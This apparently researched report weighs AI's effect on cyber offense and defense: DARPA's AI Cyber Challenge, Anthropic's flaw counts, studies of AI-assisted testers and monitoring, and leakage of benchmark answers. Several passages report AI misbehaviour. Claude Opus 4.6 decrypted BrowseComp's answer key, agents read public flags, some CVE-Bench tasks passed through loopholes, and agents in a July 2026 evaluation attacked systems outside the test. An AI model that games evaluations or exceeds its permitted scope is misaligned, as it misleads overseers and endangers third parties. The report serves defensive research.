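*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers will use AI agents that can hack, whatever responsible developers do. A tailored attack used to take so much skilled work that criminals saved it for valuable targets and used generic tools on everyone else. An agent can try thousands of systems at almost no extra cost, so an attacker can profit even if most attempts fail.

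They also doubt that developers can prevent this by filtering hacking material out of training data. In their view, the ability to attack comes mainly from general reasoning and programming skills, which a model keeps even if its developer removes every exploit from the data. An agent with tools can also look up missing information. Once attackers have a model's weights, they can remove its safety training with a little fine-tuning, so refusals and output filters no longer help.

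One argument is that defenders need agents that can carry out attacks, because a list of possible weaknesses doesn't show which ones an attacker would use. OpenAI already does something similar when it trains its models against GPT-Red's prompt injections. To avoid arming criminals, Zhuo and colleagues would confine offensive agents to isolated cyber ranges, log everything they do, and measure each version's abilities to decide how widely to release it. Developers would turn the results into suggested patches and tests, and release only separate agents that detect and repair flaws.

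Zhuo and colleagues accept that hacking is hard to teach, because records of real attacks are scarce and agents don't know many specialist tools. They acknowledge that criminals may find agents too unreliable, but reply that criminals have often adopted unreliable tools once they were cheap. AI progress may also stall, but they think it is risky to plan on that. The break-ins at AISI's Zero Energy range and the attacks the NCSC has seen since September have largely settled the questions of reliability and AI progress in their favour.

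Their claim about filtering is less convincing. Zhuo also worked on Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo, in which examples of solved CTF challenges raised a small model's score by roughly half. If adding such examples helps that much, leaving them out should make at least some models worse at attacking, though it may make little difference to a leading model that reasons well.

It is also hard to make an agent purely defensive. An agent that finds flaws so that someone can fix them also produces a list of targets, so defenders benefit only if they fix the flaws before someone else uses them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), discussing defensive AI in general, warns that tools for detecting vulnerabilities may also help attackers.

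### Planted flaws in real software

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether AI could find and fix software flaws. The organisers created deliberately vulnerable environments by adding flaws to real open-source programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that models could not have seen them in training, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026).

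Seven finalist teams entered systems that ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. A system scored points for an input that triggered a flaw, and more points for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program.

The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Some accounts still give the total as 70, a figure DARPA later corrected. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Finalists took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for such flaws.

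DARPA's figure of $152 per task understates the cost of the patches because it is an average over all successful submissions, including correct verdicts on other people's bug reports. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that the teams patched. A single team would have spent less, because the seven teams duplicated one another's work, but it would also have patched fewer flaws.

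Some patches also passed the automatic checks without properly fixing the flaw. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the inputs that triggered the planted flaws. Human reviewers examined 110 patches from these agents that had passed every automatic check, and judged 46 wrong. Some stopped the crash but left its cause in place, and one made an image library draw the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Using the agents' language model cost about $341 in total, and the human review took two person-weeks.

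Zhang and colleagues report a patch accuracy of 83.8% for the winning team and less than a third for two other finalists. Newer models probably write better patches than these from 2025, but someone still has to check them.

The competition partly supports the claim that defenders need offensive skill. Every finalist used inputs that triggered a flaw to help write patches, and four flaws in a PDF library that none of the systems managed to trigger went unpatched. But making a program crash is only a small part of an attack. The systems did not have to break into a network, move through it or avoid detection, so the results don't show that defenders need agents that can do those things.

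The real flaws the finalists found also mattered less than their number suggests. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced all 27 candidate flaws from the competition, but some no longer needed a fix because the projects had changed their code, and others did not count as security problems under a project's own rules.

The finalists have continued to use their systems on real software. FuzzingBrain, one of the resulting open-source tools, has found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of these and patched 36. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 flaws by the time a follow-up prize scheme ended in March, and that the government paid $10,000 for each. DARPA also promised to publish the finalists' systems and the challenges. Attackers can use the systems to look for flaws, and future models may learn from the challenges.

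### Many flaws found, few patched

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model before equally capable models became widely available. By late May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic (2026) also publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The table shows the figures for 2 November.

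| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, so most of Claude's findings seem to be real. But maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. Only 1,862 of those reports had gone through the firms, while Anthropic sent 3,225 directly to maintainers without outside review, so the reported flaws include many that the firms had not confirmed.

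Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "confirmed" includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix. "Patched" means a project has fixed its code, but users may not have installed the new version.

By May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported. That share should rise, since they had not had much time to deal with the latest reports, but lack of staff is also a problem. Some maintainers asked Anthropic that month to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but this presumably leaves out the flaws not yet patched, so the typical wait is probably longer. Anthropic's May report gives no cost per patch.

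Outsiders have had trouble checking these figures. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* complained that the company had released too few details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws in September. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but both sets of figures came from Anthropic. The severity gap is a good reason to be cautious about the figure of 10,000 serious flaws.

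Companies have fixed their own code much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using another Anthropic tool with the publicly available Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies could change their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. It does not report how many flaws the customers found, so we can't compare the shares that got patched.

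More people could help open-source projects catch up. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project with OpenAI in which dozens of security engineers work with maintainers. In the first week, the engineers found hundreds of bugs and submitted bug reports and 64 proposed code changes to 19 projects. Maintainers still have to review those changes, but that should take less time than writing them.

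### People who test and monitor systems with AI

The best experiment on security professionals tested people who attack systems with permission. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and matched them in pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network and report its weaknesses.

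| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Valid findings per person | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People who found a flaw on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Candidate findings for reviewers to check | 411 | 139 |

The gain is large, though it comes from one network and one AI system. The same agent working alone made 22 valid findings but never got into the internal network, so human guidance still mattered. Someone who didn't use AI got the highest individual score.

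AI also created more work for the people checking the reports. Reviewers rejected 25.5% of the candidate findings from the AI group. The averages imply that they rejected about 19% of those from the other group, so most of the extra work came from the larger number of reports rather than their lower quality.

The drawbacks matter less to criminals. A tester who exceeds the permitted scope may damage a system or break the law, but criminals are already acting without permission. They also don't need an accurate report, only one way in that works. The experiment is therefore also evidence about how much AI might help skilled attackers. RAND found no clear gain for technical participants on complete attacks, but it tested 2025 chatbots, while Yu and colleagues tested a 2026 agent.

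There is much less evidence on monitoring. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied 58 non-experts, 34 looking for phishing emails and 24 looking for intrusions in network traffic. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks a person catches with the share of their warnings that are right. With AI, the average score rose from 0.81 to 0.84 for phishing and from 0.65 to 0.77 for intrusions. Participants caught 75% of the intrusions with AI and 59% without it.

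Everyone in the intrusion task worked alone before using GPT-4, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Each person also judged only four samples of traffic. In 14 cases, participants corrected a wrong answer after GPT-4 gave them the right one, but in five they gave up a right answer because GPT-4 was wrong. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, though people may check their answers less carefully.

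*SIR-Bench*, a 2026 test for agents that investigate security alerts, used 475 attacks and 319 false alarms. Its agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. Experienced analysts typically recognise 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms, but those figures come from operational data, not the same cases.

The mix of cases also makes the agent look more useful than it might be in practice, where most alerts are harmless. If one alert in 100 were a real attack, the same rates would produce about 27 false alarms for every attack the agent caught. Analysts with typical rates would have much the same problem.

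*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes how analysts used an AI assistant that a research team put into a working security operations centre. The paper acknowledges that the analysts chose which alerts to bring to the assistant and that nobody independently checked its answers. The study can therefore show how the assistant fits into analysts' work, but not whether they catch more attacks with it.

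### When more investment helps defenders

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to search for software flaws, so who gains more depends partly on how thoroughly each side searches. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models attacks that use flaws defenders have not yet found. In the model, growing investment by both sides favours attackers when both invest little, and defenders when both invest a lot.

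Murphy and Stone (2025) explain in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* why a thorough search helps the defender. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side has found only a few flaws, they are probably different ones, so the attacker can use almost any flaw it finds. But a program has a limited number of flaws, and a defender who searches thoroughly enough can find nearly all of them.

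A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*, and the defender fixes a share *f* of the flaws it finds before an attack. The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is:

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *fp*))^*N*

The table gives the results for a program with ten flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance if defenders fix everything they find | Attacker's chance if defenders fix 90% of it |
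|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 95% | 39% | 77% |

If defenders patch every flaw they find, better searching helps attackers at first and then defenders. If they leave one in ten unfixed, they lose much of the benefit of a thorough search. The open-source projects in Anthropic's count had fixed far fewer than 90% of the flaws.

In one respect, defenders may be better off in reality. If both sides use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and a defender who searches first can fix those before the attacker starts. Developers can also check new code before they release it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the finalists' systems triggered 22 planted flaws that an ordinary automated testing tool missed, and 15 of these were in challenges where the systems could see which code had just changed. But programs keep changing, so the supply of flaws never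 runs out, whereas in the model it does.

Fixing a flaw in a popular program can protect everyone who uses it, but only after they install the update. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many poorly protected companies have escaped attack because criminals had too few skilled people to bother with them. AI makes that shortage less of a limit on criminals, as Zhuo and colleagues also argue.

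Companies that are slow to install patches could even become less safe for a while as other defenders find more flaws. Attackers can work out from a patch what it repaired, so in Swire's disclosure model, publishing one helps both sides. But if a company takes months to install the patch, attackers get most of the benefit. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that the balance can refer to different things, such as how easy attacks are or how much damage they do, and that one overall verdict is probably not useful. A software company may well become safer while a small business that uses its products becomes easier to attack.

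### Why the two sides' results are hard to compare

Researchers usually measure attackers by whether they complete an attack and defenders by how much work they produce.

| Evidence | What researchers counted | What they did not measure |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's tests of agents | Challenges solved | Success against active defenders |
| AISI's Zero Energy range | Complete break-ins | Success against active defenders |
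| AI Cyber Challenge | Planted flaws found and patched | Whether users would install the patches |
| Anthropic's open-source count | Flaws found, confirmed and patched | Attacks prevented |
| Yu and colleagues | Valid findings by authorised testers | Whether owners would fix the flaws |
| *SIR-Bench* | Alerts judged correctly | Whether anyone would stop the attack |

Costs can be misleading for the same reason. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, which paid for control of a whole simulated network. DARPA's figure was similar, at $152 per task, but that may have paid only for a verdict on a bug report. The DARPA competition also used models more than a year older, so the comparison probably makes AI look less useful for defence than it now is.

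Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that testing only attacks doesn't measure how AI helps defenders, and recommend tests in which defenders can detect and respond to the attacker. Such tests would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill, but they would still be much more informative than another range where nobody responds to alerts.

As with attackers, nobody has measured how much of the defenders' gain comes from public training ranges. The clearest link is the AI Cyber Challenge, whose finalists built systems to find and fix planted flaws, then used them to repair software in real use.

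## What limits the leakage, and at what cost?

Testbed authors, test makers and AI developers can all limit leakage, but most measures address only one or two of its three routes: accidental contamination, deliberate training and answer look-up. Canary strings and text filters reduce accidental contamination if developers use them. Private tests protect scores against all three routes but disadvantage students and small research teams. Hardly anything stops people from deliberately training a model on material that is already public.

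### Canary strings

BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, introduced canary strings in 2022. Every test file and every page discussing the tests was supposed to contain the same long hexadecimal string, so that developers could filter those documents out of their training data. Nobody would produce the string by chance, so a model that recites it was almost certainly trained on text containing it.

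According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many later benchmarks used a longer string that contained the BIG-bench one. This is sensible for a training range too. Developers who filter only for the BIG-bench string will still remove documents that contain the longer one, but they wouldn't know to filter for a completely new string. The extra characters also let the range's author check whether a model was trained on that particular range.

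*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canaries work only if developers know about them and act on them. A developer can ignore them to get a higher score, and some have other reasons not to use them. Google looks for the text of benchmark questions instead. In a reply to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, someone with direct knowledge of Google's Gemini models argued that this method is stronger because it also catches copied questions that have lost their canary. That is probably true for well-known benchmarks, but a canary would be more useful for a small training range, since Google can't search for the text of a range it doesn't know about.

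Several models can recite the BIG-bench canary string, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the base version of GPT-4 (jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4*, 2024) and Gemini 3 Pro (*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*). This is weak evidence that they were trained on the tests themselves, because articles about canaries also quote the string. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4, whose base version also recalled large portions of the code for four of 19 benchmark tasks. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI left BIG-bench out of GPT-4's published results because the model had memorised the canary, so the string helped reveal the contamination even though it had not prevented it.

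Anthropic describes its filtering in unusual detail in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report it published with the model. The company removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. It also removed documents if more than 40% of their 20-token sequences matched a test, or if they carried the BIG-bench canary or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center. Even so, rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers from AIME, an American mathematics competition, stayed in the training data. On one problem, the model made a mistake that left it adding 27,903 and 32,768. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer to the problem, which it had presumably memorised.

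(Opus 4.5 can also recite the BIG-bench string, according to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how the string got past the filter.)

CTF write-ups are likely to get through such filters in the same way, because players explain a solution in their own words and have no reason to copy a canary from the original files. Happe and Cito recommend putting canaries in a testbed's documentation as well as its code, but that covers only what the testbed's author publishes. Anthropic asks people who use public tests to add canaries to the models' responses too, which would cover records such as the AgentDojo runs that Chen and colleagues published.

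Claude Opus 4 absorbed details from transcripts that Anthropic had published in an earlier study of misbehaving models, according to the model's system card, which Willison quotes in a blog post. Additional training removed most of the effect, and Anthropic began adding canaries to the transcripts it publishes. Logs from insecure agent testbeds might have a similar effect on models trained on them, because they show agents obeying planted instructions.

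Adding a canary takes the author almost no effort. A developer who filters out the marked text loses some data, a little of which may be useful. Canaries don't prevent look-up or stop anyone who wants the material. The Cyber-Zero team, for example, set out to collect write-ups.

### Random flags, hidden answers and limited web access

Happe and Cito also suggest changing the usernames, passwords and file paths each time someone starts a testbed. Like AI Goat's changing flags, this stops a model from recalling or copying an answer, but not from reusing a method it remembers. The testbed's author has to do some extra programming, but the testbed can stay public.

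Encrypting published answers is weak protection. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that the model recognised a public test, BrowseComp, and decrypted its answer key. When Anthropic improved its checks, it found 11 unintended solutions in the runs that used several agents. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight, so the score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. An agent that looks up an answer may therefore also be able to find it honestly.

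Cutting off the web prevents most look-up, but also some legitimate work. For example, CAISI saw agents consult software manuals and use a public database of factorised numbers for cryptography puzzles. It now runs coding tests offline, while agents in its security tests may install software and visit approved sites. CAISI also found that it had never told agents not to look up Cybench flags, so it added a rule against doing so. *Search time Contamination* recommends blocking particular sources and reporting the blocks alongside the score. Test makers have to maintain the lists of blocked sources, and if they block too much, they will underestimate what an agent with ordinary web access can do.

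### Private tasks and gated ranges

An author can also keep the tasks private. CAISI uses a non-public version of CVE-Bench, a test in which agents attack software through a known flaw. This version combines some of the public tasks with additional private ones. Models cannot have memorised the private tasks unless someone has leaked them. Evaluators can also compare scores on the two sets. If the tasks are equally hard, a much higher score on the public ones suggests contamination.

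Private tasks can still have faulty scoring. CAISI found that several models had passed CVE-Bench tasks by producing the required effect on the server without using the intended flaw. Outsiders are more likely to notice such problems when a test is public. CVE-Bench's developers later fixed several loopholes in the public version. Outsiders also used the public logs of SWE-bench, a software-repair test, to work out how much one loophole had affected its results.

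Some ranges are entirely private. SpecterOps, which helped AISI build Zero Energy, rents out managed ranges for testing AI. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios based on attacks the company's staff have carried out on clients' networks. It also quotes AISI thanking SpecterOps for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's study of multi-step attacks. Restricting access makes more sense for these ranges than for Juice Shop, because an attack that worked at several real companies may well work at others.

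Gated ranges limit all three routes as long as nobody leaks them. The best evidence comes from Zero Energy, where neither memorised solutions nor looked-up ones are likely to explain the results. But a range like this takes months to build, and because access is restricted, students can't practise on it and a small team can't check AISI's result or test its own defence on the same network.

Private testbeds already make research hard to repeat. Happe and Cito found that only one of the testbeds researchers had built themselves was publicly available. Three were documented so vaguely that they would be hard to rebuild. Commercial platforms are a partial substitute, but they usually don't explain how to build their machines or guarantee that the software will stay the same. Hack The Box reserves its retired machines for paying customers.

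Some researchers keep their tests public but use only flaws disclosed after a model's training data ended. Happe and Cito object that criminals sometimes exploit a flaw before it is disclosed, so information about it may already be online. They also object that such a test leaves out older attacks, although many companies still run old systems. Live competitions, such as those in *CTFusion*, provide challenges that are certainly new, but nobody can repeat the test later under the same conditions.

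Private testing is not automatically safe, since agents in a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 attacked systems outside the test.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Developers can also remove whole subjects from training data to keep a model from learning them. The best experiments come from biology and medicine. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out text related to biological threats. They searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list, which flagged about 8% of the pretraining data. The strictest version removed every flagged document. In another version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computing power.

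In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They wanted their models, which had up to 1.8 billion weights, to learn biology but not medicine. One reason to filter tokens is that a model can learn from fragments, as OpenAI's GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from occasional French phrases in English pages. Similarly, a page about web development might contain one paragraph on how to break into a site, and a token filter could remove only that paragraph.

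In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, then measured how much training on those proteins it took to restore the lost ability.

| Study | Ability lost | Ability kept | Resistance to retraining |
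|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Knowledge related to biological threats, down to chance on one of two tests | Scores on general tests | Withstood 10,000 steps of training on the removed subject |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical knowledge, down to about chance on two exams | Biology and other subjects | About ten times that of a leading method for removing knowledge after training |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Part of the ability to predict viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them | Almost all performance on other proteins | Recovery cost $47–79 for the largest model |

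In the two studies that compared model sizes, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Their largest document-filtered model was comparable to an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. All of these models are tiny compared with leading ones, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

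How well filtering resists an attacker depends on whether the attacker can get the missing data. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, so 10,000 steps is a big improvement. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length on O'Brien's models costs about $50 in computing, and they conclude that anyone with a suitable dataset could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. The $100 figure may be too low, because O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant throughout the attack, so a full recovery might take longer. They agree that computing is cheap and expect the data to be the main obstacle. The biology datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

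Filtering did not stop models from using information they received later. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Another defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented this. No model withstood further training combined with supplied information.

### Why hacking is harder to filter

None of these experiments covered hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing offensive text. A flag or the details of a particular vulnerability fit their description of a precise fact. Skill at solving challenges fits it much less well, because it combines reading code, running programs, interpreting errors and trying again, which ordinary programming also teaches.

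The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses coding as an example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, because coding ability is commercially valuable but also helps with attacks. The words a keyword filter for hacking might target, such as "vulnerability" and "exploit", also appear in security updates, bug reports and advice to administrators. Removing all of those pages would make the model worse for defenders too.

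Still, hacking may be partly separable from programming. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge without a noticeable loss in the closely related field of biology. SWE-agent-LM was trained to repair software but did poorly on CTF challenges. Filtering out write-ups and attack tutorials might therefore weaken a small model's attacks while preserving most of its programming ability, though it would probably have less effect on a leading model.

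The lost ability would also be easier to restore than in biology. Anyone can download thousands of write-ups for free, as the Cyber-Zero team did, whereas good data on dangerous biology is scarce. An attacker doesn't need write-ups, because a model can practise on a working challenge and get an automatic score for every attempt. There is no equally cheap and quick way to check an experiment with a virus. Zhuo and colleagues point out that a filtered agent could also look up techniques online.

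Filtering therefore mainly limits accidental contamination. It takes computing power and staff time from the developer, and may make the product less useful. Security professionals who rely on the model would also lose access to the removed material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their weights private could let the model search a database of this material when it serves trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe a related technique that concentrates the risky knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer can remove from the public version and keep in a version for trusted users. In security, both approaches would require checking who counts as a defender, which a large company can prove more easily than a student or a volunteer who maintains open-source software.

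### Filtering for fair scores

When developers say they have "decontaminated" their data, they usually mean they have removed test questions, not dangerous knowledge. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) carefully removed test questions from data meant to train models for security work. They started with vulnerability records, descriptions of attack techniques, detection rules and tests that imitate attackers, then used a language model to turn this material into textbook chapters, questions and conversations.

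Before this rewriting, the researchers removed vulnerability records that appeared in two parts of the CTI-Bench test. They also removed code linked to the validation and test sets of PrimeVul, which measures how well models detect vulnerable code. Afterwards, they searched all the training data for 13-token sequences that matched a test. The order matters because a search for matching text could easily miss a paraphrased test question, as Anthropic found with AIME.

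The resulting models gained an average of 13.1 percentage points across the security tests at 8 billion weights, and 8.6 points at 32 billion. The filtering makes it less likely that these gains come from memorised answers, but it was not meant to make the models less able to help an attacker. If the filter worked, the higher scores are better evidence that the models learned about security, including attack techniques.

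A developer can therefore truthfully call its data decontaminated even if it trained on every public write-up of challenges outside its tests, much as Cyber-Zero did. Readers should check which purpose a model's filtering served.

### What a testbed author can choose

The author of a new testbed decides how much to publish, and when.

| Choice | Accidental contamination | Deliberate training | Look-up | Who bears the cost |
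|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Depends on developers' filters | No protection | No protection | People who use the testbed to measure models |
| Withhold solutions | Some protection until players post their own | Little protection if the challenges are public | Some protection until players post their own | Learners who get stuck |
| Delay solutions | Protects models trained before the release | Little protection if the challenges are public | Some protection until the release | Learners during the wait |
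| Restrict access | Strong protection unless someone leaks the testbed | Strong protection against outsiders | Strong protection | Students, small teams and anyone checking the results |

The drawback of publishing everything is clearest for tests such as the NYU benchmark, where an agent found and read the public flags. It matters much less for a teaching application such as Juice Shop, because nobody needs an accurate AI score on it and complete solutions help learners who have no teacher.

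There is little evidence that withholding solutions works. The *AICrypto* comparison doesn't show whether it does, because the challenges with official solutions were probably harder. The CTF-Dojo results suggest that withholding does not prevent deliberate training, since models solved many challenges without a write-up and a developer can train another model on records of those successful attempts. Withholding also makes it harder for evaluators to catch cheating. CAISI's automatic log checks became more reliable when it supplied the intended solutions, which is one reason it suggests sharing them on request rather than keeping them secret.

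The evidence for delay is also indirect. A model cannot have memorised a solution written after its training ended, but a later model can. Players may also publish solutions before the organisers do, unless the organisers persuade them to wait. A delay is most useful for a competition or test with a known end date, after which the organisers can release everything for teaching.

Restricting access has the strongest evidence, from Zero Energy, but also the greatest drawbacks. Lending a range to universities or running other teams' agents on it for them can reduce those drawbacks. Zhuo and colleagues' proposal for audited ranges would need similar arrangements.

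For a teaching application with invented flaws, it seems best to publish everything, with random flags and a canary that includes the BIG-bench string. These precautions take little work, and a walkthrough of a fake shop gives attackers little help. A range that reproduces a real organisation's network should stay restricted, because its solutions could work on the real one. Insecure agent testbeds are a harder case, since wording that fools a practice agent might also fool a commercial one. Their developers could publish the environment and enough worked examples to teach from, and keep a separate set of attacks for testing, much as CAISI does with CVE-Bench. Students could still practise, and researchers could check whether a defence works against attacks that weren't in the model's training data.
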